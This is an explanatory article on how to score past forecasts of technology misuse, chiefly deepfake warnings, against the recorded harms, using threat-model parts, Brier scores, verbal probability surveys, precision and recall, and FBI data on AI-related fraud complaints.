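# How accurate past forecasts of technology misuse were, and what that says about AI threat models

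## What a misuse forecast claims, and why its accuracy matters

A misuse forecast is a published statement that some actor will use a technology to cause a stated harm. Older forecasts concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and drones. Since 2017, researchers, officials and journalists have added many about artificial intelligence. Some forecasts give a date, few give a probability, and many describe only what somebody could do. People act on them anyway, often before anyone can see the harm, so it matters how often they have come true.

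Deepfakes are the best-known case. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered recording or image that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. In early 2019 the legal scholars Chesney and Citron wrote in *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War* that perhaps the most acute threat of the new technology was that a well-timed forgery could tip an election. Five years later the World Economic Forum still ranked AI-driven misinformation first among global risks for the next two years. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) reviewed incidents from 2022 to 2026 and found that most of the harm came from sexual images of private people and fraud with cloned voices, and that no deepfake video had demonstrably decided any of the large national elections of 2024. Raza was writing a position paper to argue for shifting research effort, and its harm figures come from FBI complaints,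 a child-protection hotline, surveys and news reports, each of which misses many cases. Its findings are still a reason to examine the forecasts closely, because how wrong they were depends on what the forecasters claimed, which is harder to establish than it seems.

### Misuse, dual use and synthetic media

Definitions of misuse agree that a person has to intend harm, but they differ on whether the harm must also be against the developer's wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, limits the word to cases in which a user deliberately has an AI system cause harm against the developer's wishes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines misuse without reference to the developer, as any case in which an AI system assists a human actor in causing harm.

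The two definitions differ on "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The vast majority of these apps explicitly target women, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The apps do what their makers intended, so using them is not misuse under the DeepMind definition. That definition is sensible for a company trying to keep bad actors away from its own models, but a record of harm needs the wider one, because the woman in the picture is harmed whether or not the app's maker intended it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, lists what misuse usually includes: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale disinformation, violent crime, fraud, and sexual images of children or of people who did not consent. Sexual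 images of people who did not consent are called non-consensual intimate imagery, whether they are real photographs or AI-generated.

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, and almost every technology in this field is dual-use. Chesney and Citron mention a company that hopes to restore speech to people who have lost their voices, but similar software can also imitate someone's daughter on the phone. We can therefore know that a tool exists and works well without knowing which of its uses people will adopt.

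Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered, so it includes deepfakes but also, for example, a propaganda article written by a chatbot. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections, found more kinds of political use than journalists and fact-checkers there had expected. It sorts these uses into four categories, by whether the fakery is obvious or hidden and whether it promotes or attacks someone. The standard warning about deepfakes concerns only the category in which hidden fakery is used to attack someone.

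### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who would cause a harm, by what means, against whom, how badly and how likely. It is easier to check against events when split into actor, means, target, scale and date, with a single likelihood for the whole combination. The table does this for a commuter's worry about a bicycle, and for Chesney and Citron's hypothetical fake video of Emmanuel Macron on the eve of the 2017 French election.

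| Part | Question | Bicycle at the station | Forged video of a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who does it? | A thief working alone | Russian hackers |
| Means | With what? | Bolt cutters | A video of Macron seeming to admit corruption, posted on social media |
| Target | Against whom? | A commuter who parks there daily | The candidate and the voters |
| Scale | How badly? | One bicycle, worth 600 euros | The result of a national election |
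| Date | By when? | The end of the year | None: the scenario reworks an election already past |

Each part of a forecast can be wrong on its own. Suppose the commuter buys a chain that resists bolt cutters, and the thief unscrews the front wheel. The commuter was right to expect a theft but spent the money badly, because they predicted the wrong means. A forecast about deepfakes can similarly be right about the misuse and wrong about who commits it. In the South Korean school cases that Raza describes, most of the identified suspects were minors, and the images circulated in group chats. Someone who had predicted only that people would make malicious deepfakes would have been right, but a school that had prepared for Russian hackers would not have benefited.

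Warnings about AI are often vaguest about who would misuse it. Chesney and Citron say that almost anyone with a laptop could use the tools, which may be true but rules out very few people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) tries to be more specific by describing adversaries through several separate attributes, each with its own tiers, drawn largely from research on terrorism and cybersecurity. Developers can then design tests of a model around the people who might plausibly misuse it.

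An estimate of the scale of misuse should count only the harm a technology adds. Thieves stole bicycles before anyone sold a cordless angle grinder, so a threat model for the grinder should exclude thefts that would have happened without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* likewise distinguishes the harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm that AI enables. Heavy use also doesn't imply a large effect. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put that sum at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, but Javaid (2026) titled a report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

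### Four kinds of statement

Bengio and colleagues list forecasting, scenario planning and threat modelling as separate methods for identifying risks. Public warnings usually mix them, so readers have to work out what sort of statement a warning was before they can judge whether it was accurate.

A probability forecast gives the chance, such as 70%, that an event will happen by a certain date. Judging a forecaster's accuracy takes many forecasts, because a single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 70%. If an event forecast at 99% does not happen, however, that is strong evidence against the forecast.

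A dated prediction says that something will happen by a certain time, without giving a number. *Replicating Reality* (Hogan, 2020) contains an unusually plain example. It predicted in April 2020 that virtually undetectable deepfakes would be a reality by the end of that year. Once the date has passed, anyone can mark this right or wrong, provided they agree on whether the fakes must fool a forensic laboratory or a person scrolling on a phone. They can't tell how sure Hogan was. The prediction is also about a capability, so it could come true without anyone being harmed. *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes* (Charlet and Citron, 2019) comes closer to predicting harm. It said in September 2019 that it was "only a matter of time" before malicious fakes of a major candidate in the 2020 presidential race appeared. This gives a target and a rough date but no scale, so a single clip that few people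 saw would fulfil it.

A scenario is a claim that something could happen. Chesney and Citron open with three, each involving a forged recording: a video of the Israeli prime minister seeming to plan assassinations in Tehran, an audio clip of Iranian officials plotting to kill Sunni leaders in Iraq, and a video of an American general burning a Koran. No number of years without such a forgery would show that these scenarios were impossible. Readers can instead check whether the people in a scenario could do what it describes with the tools they have, and whether each step leads to the next. They can also check whether a set of scenarios included the harms that later occurred. Problems arise when readers take "could" for "will", and some writers do little to prevent this.

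A ranking of concerns, such as the World Economic Forum's in 2024, claims that some risks are greater than others. It is wrong if a lower-ranked risk did more damage over the same period, but not merely because the top-ranked risk did little. Rankings also tend to blur likelihood and severity, since a person may put a risk first for either reason and readers can't tell which from the list.

The same text can make more than one kind of claim, and some kinds may prove more accurate than others. Chesney and Citron describe possibilities that include blackmail and intimidation, and they note that people were already putting others' faces into pornography without consent. Their scenarios cover a good part of what followed. But they also call the political uses the most frightening, and that ranking has to be judged separately.

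### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A standard way to score forecasts that give a number starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable past cases. If thieves took 4 of every 100 bicycles parked at the station last year, the base rate is 4%, and a commuter with no other information should estimate a 4% chance that their bicycle will be stolen.

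A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is easy to achieve without distinguishing between cases. If 4% of bicycles are stolen, someone who gives every bicycle a 4% chance of theft is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help the owner of a bicycle with a rusty lock, which is at higher risk.

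The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both things. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, and complete certainty in the wrong direction scores 1. For a set of forecasts one takes the average. The squaring has a useful consequence, which is that exaggeration does not pay. A person who really believes in a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

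Many misuse forecasts concern rare events, for which even an uninformative forecast can get a low Brier score. If 4 of 100 bicycles are stolen, a forecaster who gave each one a 30% chance of theft scores 0.106, one who gave each the 4% base rate scores 0.0384, and one who gave each 0% scores 0.04. The fair comparison is therefore with a forecaster who knows only the base rate, and meteorologists call improvement over such a baseline "skill". The score also ignores severity, so failing to predict an epidemic counts no more than failing to predict a bicycle theft. For a harm that has never happened, there are no past cases from which to calculate a base rate. Someone has to decide which other events are comparable, and people who disagree about the risk tend to disagree about that too.

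### What rests on these forecasts

AI developers cannot wait for severe harm before they decide how to prevent it, so their safety work begins with a forecast. In the procedure that Shah and colleagues describe, staff write out the most plausible ways an attacker could do severe damage with a model, and the damage to expect. From these pathways they infer which model abilities would signal danger, then build tests for those abilities and set thresholds on the tests. To time the safeguards, they also forecast when a model will cross a threshold. If staff omit a pathway at the start, all the later steps omit it too.

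Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on tests of this kind. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Developers do not always say how probable a misuse scenario is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one published safety plan under which the company tracks a risk if a "plausible" threat model leads to severe harm, and works out the detailed threat models only after choosing which risks to track. The evaluation finds very little on how the company arrives at probability or severity, and asks for explicit estimates of both. In effect, the company uses a plausible scenario in place of a probability forecast. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes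 setting limits by expected harm instead, which is the damage from each outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of 1,000 victims and a certainty of 10 victims have the same expected harm. This method makes the assumptions visible, but errors in them carry over to the result. Overstating the probability by a factor of five overstates the expected harm by the same factor.

Research effort follows forecasts too. Raza sorted 389 papers on deepfake detection by the threat they addressed and found that 276 (71%) dealt with video of public figures, while one dealt with intimate images that people make of their peers. The sorting relied on keywords, and the sample underrepresents the security conferences where some of the work on intimate imagery appears, but closing a gap of 276 to 1 would take a great many overlooked papers.

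People may prepare for a harm that does not come, or fail to prepare for one that does. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed. Both mistakes can occur together, since effort that goes to one threat is not available for another. Raza accuses the detection field of making both at once.

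An unneeded precaution does not by itself prove that a forecast was bad. If a bicycle has a 4% risk of being stolen, a commuter who insures it at a fair premium for that risk has made no error when nobody steals it, but one who pays the premium for a 30% risk has. Deepfake forecasts are harder to judge, and Raza considers two defences of them. The first is that the decisive election forgery may not have arrived yet, and 2028 may differ from 2024. Raza grants this, but answers that a possible future harm should not receive most of the effort while present harms get too little. The second is that the preparations may have worked. A warning that proves false because people acted on it is a self-defeating forecast, and it would be unfair to count it as an error. Raza doubts that this happened, because journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed the known fakes without much help from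 detection software, and no published record shows software suppressing a forgery that would otherwise have done the damage. That is a fair answer to anyone who credits the software, but it leaves open whether years of warnings had made the journalists and users more watchful. Settling that would require evidence of what they did differently because of the warnings.

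## Turning old warnings into claims that can be scored

Few people who warn about misuse write their warnings to be scored later. Someone else has to turn them into claims that events can confirm or contradict, and that person can bias the result at every stage, often without noticing. The best protection is to make the choices in a fixed order and look at the outcomes last.

1. Choose the documents by a rule written down in advance, such as every report on AI misuse that a named set of institutions published between two dates.
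2. Extract every claim about future harm from each document, including the dull ones.
3. Fill in the actor, means, target, scale and date of each claim, with its likelihood. Where the author left a part blank, leave it blank.
4. Write a resolution rule for each claim, saying what evidence would make it true.
5. Have a second person code the same claims without seeing the first person's answers, then settle the differences.
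6. Look up what happened.

### What goes wrong without each step

Starting with the famous failures is an unreliable shortcut. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that most arguments on the subject were anecdotal. Writers listed a few old forecasts that looked prescient to argue that long-range forecasting was feasible, or a few that had failed badly to argue that it was hopeless.

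Selective quotation can make the same forecasters look very accurate or very inaccurate. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate all 100. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), the panel judged about 45% of the full list accurate.

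Choosing forecasts by a rule keeps researchers from picking the ones they know came true. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020. They dropped those with a vague time horizon or too little technical detail, which left five sources, one of them a novel. Their results therefore describe only forecasters who were willing to be specific.

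Extracting every claim matters because a document usually contains several, as Chesney and Citron's does, and an analyst's choice of only one would partly determine the verdict. Counting every claim equally creates a smaller problem, because long documents then dominate the total. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study that Open Philanthropy commissioned, checked 435 forecasts, of which 76 came from one OECD report and only one from the US National Intelligence Council. It therefore helps to give results by document as well as in total.

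Coders who do not fill in the five parts beforehand tend to fill them in from hindsight. If a warning about fake nudes does not say who will make them, a coder who has since read about schoolboys doing so will be inclined to read schoolboys into it. Without a fixed resolution rule, the analyst can also choose a generous or a harsh one afterwards. The choice affects the score, as Kott and Perconti found when they scored the same 81 statements in three ways. The average mark from their expert assessors was 0.76 out of 1. Counting every statement that was at least half true gave 81%, and counting every statement that pointed to a still-promising line of research gave 89%. They published all three figures, but another analyst could have published only the one that best supported their argument.

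A second coder reveals wording that can be read in several ways. Albright's judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, and they agreed least on phrases such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The second coder has to work independently, because someone who sees the first answer may be too ready to accept it. In Mullins's study, a senior analyst reviewed each finished verification, which catches errors of fact but carries that risk.

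Raw agreement between coders can also overstate how reliable their coding is. If two coders each mark 70% of claims as "did not happen" and the rest as "happened", they will agree on 58% of claims by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agree on 80%, they are only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

Keeping outcomes until last is the hardest step to follow, because anyone who codes deepfake warnings today already knows how the 2024 elections went. It helps partly to have one group write the rules and another collect the outcomes, or to publish the plan first. Muehlhauser registered the plan for the commissioned study in advance, so readers can tell that Mullins used a slightly different set of documents.

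### Three warnings, coded

The claims below differ mainly in how much the forecaster left unspecified. The first is a real bet, and the other two are invented examples of a familiar kind of claim.

| Part | The 2018 wager | "A deepfake is bound to tip an election sooner or later" | "Unless the world acts, terrorists will probably use a biological weapon within five years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone | Not stated | Terrorists |
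| Means | A video made with machine learning | A deepfake | A biological weapon |
| Target | A political candidate | Voters | Not stated |
| Scale | More than 2 million views before anyone debunks it | A changed result | One attack |
| Date | End of 2018 | None | Five years |
| Likelihood | Not stated | Certain, eventually | Probable, if the world does not act |

In June 2018, Yale law researcher Rebecca Crootof bet Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, that there would be a deepfake video scandal. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) ties the bet to the US midterm elections in its headline, but Political Wire, quoting *Wired*, says it covered a campaign anywhere in the world. Anyone scoring the bet would have to settle its scope before looking at outcomes, though here the scope seems to make no difference. That December, Hwang wrote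 in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that the technology had not appeared in the midterms at all. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024) described the wager as an early expression of doubt that proved justified, and mentioned no qualifying video from any other country.

The bet is easy to score because anyone can look up whether a video reached 2 million views, but views are only a stand-in for harm. Crootof would have won with a ridiculous clip that got 3 million views and changed nobody's vote. A clip that 50,000 people saw in a very close district might have changed the winner, but it would not have counted. Hwang's next bet was that deepfakes would make no "significant" appearance in the 2020 elections. That is closer to what people care about but much harder to score, because someone first has to define "significant".

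The "sooner or later" claim can come true but can never prove false. It also says very little about the size of the risk. If the chance of a decisive deepfake is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the annual probability p is 2%, the chance that the event has happened at least once is 18% after ten years and passes 50% in the thirty-fifth. If p is 30%, it passes 50% in the second year. Forecasters with either estimate could honestly write "sooner or later", but an election official would want to prepare very differently for the two. When a warning gives no date, the coder should not invent one. If the document implies a date, for example by asking for funds to protect a particular election, the coder can use it and record where it came from. Otherwise the coder leaves the claim undated and excludes it from any accuracy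 score, because it could only be counted as a success.

The conditional claim predicts an attack unless the world acts, which is roughly the form of the best-known warning from the 2008 US commission on weapons of mass destruction. If the world does not act, the coder can score the forecast like any other. If the world acts and no attack comes, the coder should mark the forecast void, because nobody can tell whether it was right. An attack that comes despite action belongs on the list of realized harms, but the forecaster made no claim about that case.

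A warning that harm will follow unless governments act is hard to score, because governments nearly always do something. If five years pass without the harm, the forecaster's supporters can credit a new treaty, while critics object that it was never funded. The resolution rule therefore has to define in advance what counts as acting, such as a law in force or spending above a stated sum. John Vanston, who chaired a forecasting consultancy, argues that the best forecasts are often self-defeating, because they prompt people to prevent what was predicted. Some surely are, but as a general defence this would turn every miss into a success. Anyone who uses it should be able to show that the harm was rarer where people took the precaution than where they did not.

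### How much probability there is in "likely" and "could"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that issued the estimate, writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the chairman and his colleagues had understood something considerably lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

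Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. He wanted writers to use "possible" only for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". Many colleagues ignored the scale or laughed at it.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, tested such words on 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts agreed more about "likely" than Kent's story might suggest. Their most common answer was 70%, and 83% of them came within ten points of it. For "could", the most common answer was 50%, but only 60% of analysts came within ten points. That share fell to 53% for "possibly" and 49% for "serious possibility". Policy officers also tended to read lower odds into the same words than analysts did,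 so the people who act on a warning may discount it without knowing. Wark's respondents read estimates for a living, and there is little reason to expect newspaper readers to agree more closely. Muehlhauser cites several later surveys in which such words covered a wide range of odds, but had not checked them.

This matters for misuse forecasts because so many of them use the word "could". Hetzner (2024), for example, is headlined *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*. A reader who shared the most common view in Wark's survey would take that as a 50% chance, when the experts may have meant only that it was not impossible. Even the 50% is hard to interpret, because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint. If a respondent thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90%, Wark recorded the answer as 50%.

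Retrospective studies have treated qualifiers in opposite ways. Mullins counted statements with "will", "should", "likely" or "probably" as predictions that the event would happen, and discarded those with "may", "could" or "perhaps" as not being forecasts. Kott and Perconti deleted the qualifiers, so "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available by 2020" became "X will be available by 2020". A statement that something "could" happen would therefore be left out of Mullins's study but scored as a flat prediction in Kott and Perconti's. Neither method suits misuse warnings, because Mullins's would exclude much of the literature and Kott and Perconti's would attribute to careful writers predictions they never made.

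Probability words should be converted to numbers only when readers agree on what they mean, and each should become a range. If "likely" means 60% to 80%, its Brier score is between 0.04 and 0.16 when the event happens and between 0.36 and 0.64 when it does not, which is imprecise but usable. In Wark's survey, "possibly" ranged from 10% to 80%, so its score when the event does not happen could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.64, which is too wide to be useful. Claims with "could" or "possibly" should therefore get no Brier score, but they can still be used to check whether anyone had thought of a harm before it occurred.

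For new warnings, Muehlhauser describes naming a judge or panel to decide on a set date whether a loosely worded forecast came true. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a question about whether a new energy technology would prove effective, naming two people to settle it and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. This takes effort, and the forecaster has to predict the judges' decision as well as the event, but a warning about "serious disruption" could at least be scored.

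### The five verdicts

Scoring a forecast only as right or wrong leaves out most of the information someone needs to correct a threat model. The table defines five verdicts and illustrates them with the forecast that a thief with bolt cutters will steal a commuter's bicycle from the station by the end of the year.

| Verdict | When to give it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Happened as described | Every part the forecaster stated meets the resolution rule | A thief cuts the chain in October |
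| Happened in another form | The same kind of harm occurs on time and at the stated scale, but the actor, means or target differs | Two men lift the bicycle into a van in October, chain and all |
| Happened later | Everything matches except the date | A thief cuts the chain the following March |
| Has not happened | No matching harm by the day of scoring | The bicycle is still there |
| Happened without being forecast | A harm occurs that no claim in the sample covers | Someone snatches the commuter's phone on the platform |

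"Happened in another form" is the easiest verdict to abuse, because a generous scorer can find some resemblance between almost any harm and any warning. The resolution rule should specify beforehand which parts of the warning may differ. If both the means and the target are different, scorers should usually treat the harm as unforecast. The rule should also limit how late the harm can occur. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. That margin is reasonable for "around 2000" but wrong for "by the end of 2018", which is a deadline. If the date has not yet passed, "has not happened" should carry a note that the claim is still open, and scorers should leave the claim out of the totals.

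### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of forecast harms that occurred, and recall is the share of actual harms that someone had forecast. Suppose a search by a fixed rule finds 20 dated claims whose deadlines have passed. Five happened as described, three happened in another form, two happened late and ten have not happened. Precision is 5/20, or 25%, on a strict count that includes only the first five, and 10/20, or 50%, on a generous count that adds the harms that came late or in another form. Suppose a separate list of harms to date has 16 entries, ten of which match those claims. Recall is then 5/16, or 31%, on the strict count and 10/16, or 63%, on the generous one.

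Someone who scored only the 20 warnings would get the precision figures right but miss the six harms that none of them covered. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap in their own study. They counted forecast technologies that failed to appear but not technologies that appeared without a forecast, and they consider the second kind of failure just as serious. Measuring recall requires a list of harms compiled without consulting the warnings.

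Precision and recall are each easy to improve at the expense of the other. A writer can get excellent recall by listing 200 things that could go wrong, or perfect precision by predicting only that fraud will continue. Collections of scenarios have little or no precision, so for these the analyst can report how many possibilities the author listed for each harm that occurred.

### Scoring a ranking

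A ranking of concerns is scored differently, by comparing it with a ranking of the harms that occurred. In this invented example, a cyclists' association ranked five risks at the station in January and added up the year's losses in December.

| Risk | Rank of concern | Losses (euros) | Rank of harm | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised gang empties the racks | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Lone thief takes a bicycle | 2 | 9,000 | 2 | 0 |
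| Vandalism | 3 | 1,500 | 4 | 1 |
| Theft of wheels and lights | 4 | 14,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Deliberate sale of faulty locks | 5 | 4,000 | 3 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the match. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and the formula is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of risks. Here the squared differences add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180/120 = −0.5. The association worried in roughly the wrong order. With only five risks, though, a random shuffle would do as badly or worse more than one time in five, so the figure deserves little weight by itself. It also ignores amounts. The association's top two concerns made up 32% of the losses, which is probably the more useful number for somebody dividing a budget.

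If a gang came once in ten years and took bicycles worth 200,000 euros, the expected loss would be 20,000 euros a year, and the association would have been right to rank it first. One year of losses can test a ranking of everyday harms, but assessing rare disasters requires a longer record or some other kind of evidence.

### What earlier retrospective studies found

Published accuracy rates for technology forecasts vary widely. According to Kott and Perconti, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found success rates of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. The forecasts in Kott and Perconti's own study looked 20 to 30 years ahead and scored 76%. Of Mullins's 435 long-range forecasts, which also covered subjects such as population and the economy, 152 (35%) succeeded.

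Much of the disagreement probably comes from the resolution rules. Fye and colleagues used the same 30% margin as Mullins, so a forecast failed if the technology arrived too early. In Mullins's study, one forecast made in 1964 for 1984 failed because what it predicted had existed since 1942. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a working, tested system, or one on sale or in trial use, existed anywhere by 2020. A wider window also makes a random guess more likely to succeed, so an accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule and what a guess would have scored under it. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time with a 30% margin and 60% of the time with a 100% margin.

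Even so, some patterns recur. Forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than the rest. Their accuracy was about 80% in Albright's study, against less than 50% for other fields, and 0.87 against 0.65 in Kott and Perconti's. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than expert opinion, at 48% against 16% in Mullins's sample. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters' confidence was a weak guide to their accuracy. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of their forecasts, but Muehlhauser, after considering more charitable readings, concluded that they were hugely overconfident.

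The evidence on which forecasting methods are most accurate is weaker than it appears. Nearly all of Mullins's expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the comparison may reflect the accuracy of that report more than the accuracy of experts in general. Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, although one method scored 16% and the random guess scored 21%. The statistical test showed only that this shortfall could be due to chance, which is a much weaker result. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, found its random-guess baseline unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

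Nobody has a good figure for the share of forecasts too vague to score. Mullins rejected 8 of 769, or 1%, but the researchers had screened for vague language before extracting any forecasts. An earlier and larger study by the same firm rejected 187 of 2,279, or 8%, as insufficiently specific, timely, complete or relevant, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Both figures are best read as minimums. Even among the usable forecasts, the researchers could verify only 57% in Mullins's study and 50% in the earlier one. Muehlhauser quotes a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1964 forecast that there would be "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but no one can say how accurate a weather forecast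 must be to count as reliable.

These studies also mostly measure whether a technology arrived, which tests only the part of a threat model that concerns means. Kott and Perconti deliberately left the use of weapons out of their rule because it depends on politics and war, which they thought deserved separate forecasts. So even their 76% figure doesn't show how often misuse forecasts come true.

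## Measuring the harm that actually happened

Scoring misuse forecasts requires a record of the harm that followed, but no complete record exists for AI. Police forces, hotlines, survey researchers, journalists and AI companies each record part of it for their own purposes. Anyone using their figures needs to know who had to notice the harm and who had to report it before it was counted.

| Source | What it counts | Who reports | What it misses |
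|---|---|---|---|
| Police complaint data | Complaints and money lost | Victims, or people acting for them | Victims who stay silent or don't know that AI was involved |
| Child-protection hotlines | Illegal webpages, images and videos | The public, children themselves and the hotline's own analysts | Encrypted chats, and all adult victims |
| Victim surveys | People who say that something happened to them | A sample of the public | Victims who never found out, and harms too rare to show up in a sample |
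| News-based incident databases | Individual incidents | Journalists, then the editors who choose among their stories | Ordinary cases that no journalist covers |
| AI companies' misuse reports | Accounts and operations that a company caught | The company's own staff | Misuse of other companies' models, and of models that people run themselves |

Surveys can show what share of people a harm has reached, including people who didn't report it to any authority, but they measure rare harms poorly. If 1% of the population had been depicted in fake nudes, a survey of 2,000 people would find about 20 victims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. If 1% of everyone else misread the question and answered yes, the number of victims would appear to double. Surveys also have to repeat the same questions to show change. Raza relies mainly on a 2018 literature review, which gives a baseline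 from before most deepfakes but can't show how many people deepfakes have harmed since.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of misuse on their own services. Their staff can read the instructions an offender typed, which victims can't, so these reports are good evidence of how people misuse AI. They are poor evidence of how much harm results, because the number of cases found depends on how hard staff looked, and the company often can't tell whether a scam message fooled anyone. The reports also omit software that people run on their own computers, which is a serious gap for sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, offenders took up several open-source video generators as soon as they came out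 in 2025.

### The FBI's complaints about AI

People who lose money or data to online crime can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. It labels 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI Related", and these account for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The average loss was about $39,900 for these complaints and $20,700 for all complaints.

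In this system, AI is a label added to complaints rather than a separate crime type. It can be attached to any of the ten costliest types in an IC3 brochure, which run from investment fraud to card and cheque fraud. A complaint gets the label if it contains any reference to artificial intelligence. That would include a complaint from someone who heard a clone of their son's voice, but also one from someone who put money into a fake fund that advertised AI stock-picking, even if a person wrote every message.

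| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

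Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, so the 4.3% depends heavily on how accurately complaints about that one crime are labeled as AI-related. The crime types that the FBI lists for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496 complaints, so readers can't tell what the other 40% were about.

The shares may be too low because victims often can't tell that AI was involved. An employee who gets a well-written email from a fake supplier can't know that a chatbot wrote it, which may be why the share for business email compromise is so small. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. It may be right about the victims, but the gap would be just as large if most investment scams did not use AI.

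Many victims never complain, which lowers the totals. This lowers the AI share only if victims of AI scams complain less often than other victims. The totals also depend on where people complain. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, cites Federal Trade Commission figures that put investment scam losses in 2025 at $7.9 billion, while the FBI's figure was $8.6 billion.

The shares may be too high because the label is so loose, and because people who have read about AI scams may blame AI for ordinary ones. Both errors fit into one formula. If a fraction g of the labelled losses really involved AI, and victims mentioned AI in a fraction m of all the losses that involved it, the true figure in millions of dollars is

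893 × g / m

If half the labelled losses really involved AI and victims mentioned AI in 90% of the cases that did, the true figure would be $496 million, or 2.4% of all losses. If 80% really involved AI and victims mentioned it in only a quarter of such cases, the figure would be about $2.9 billion, or 14%. These fractions are invented, but the FBI doesn't publish the real ones, and its report is consistent with either result.

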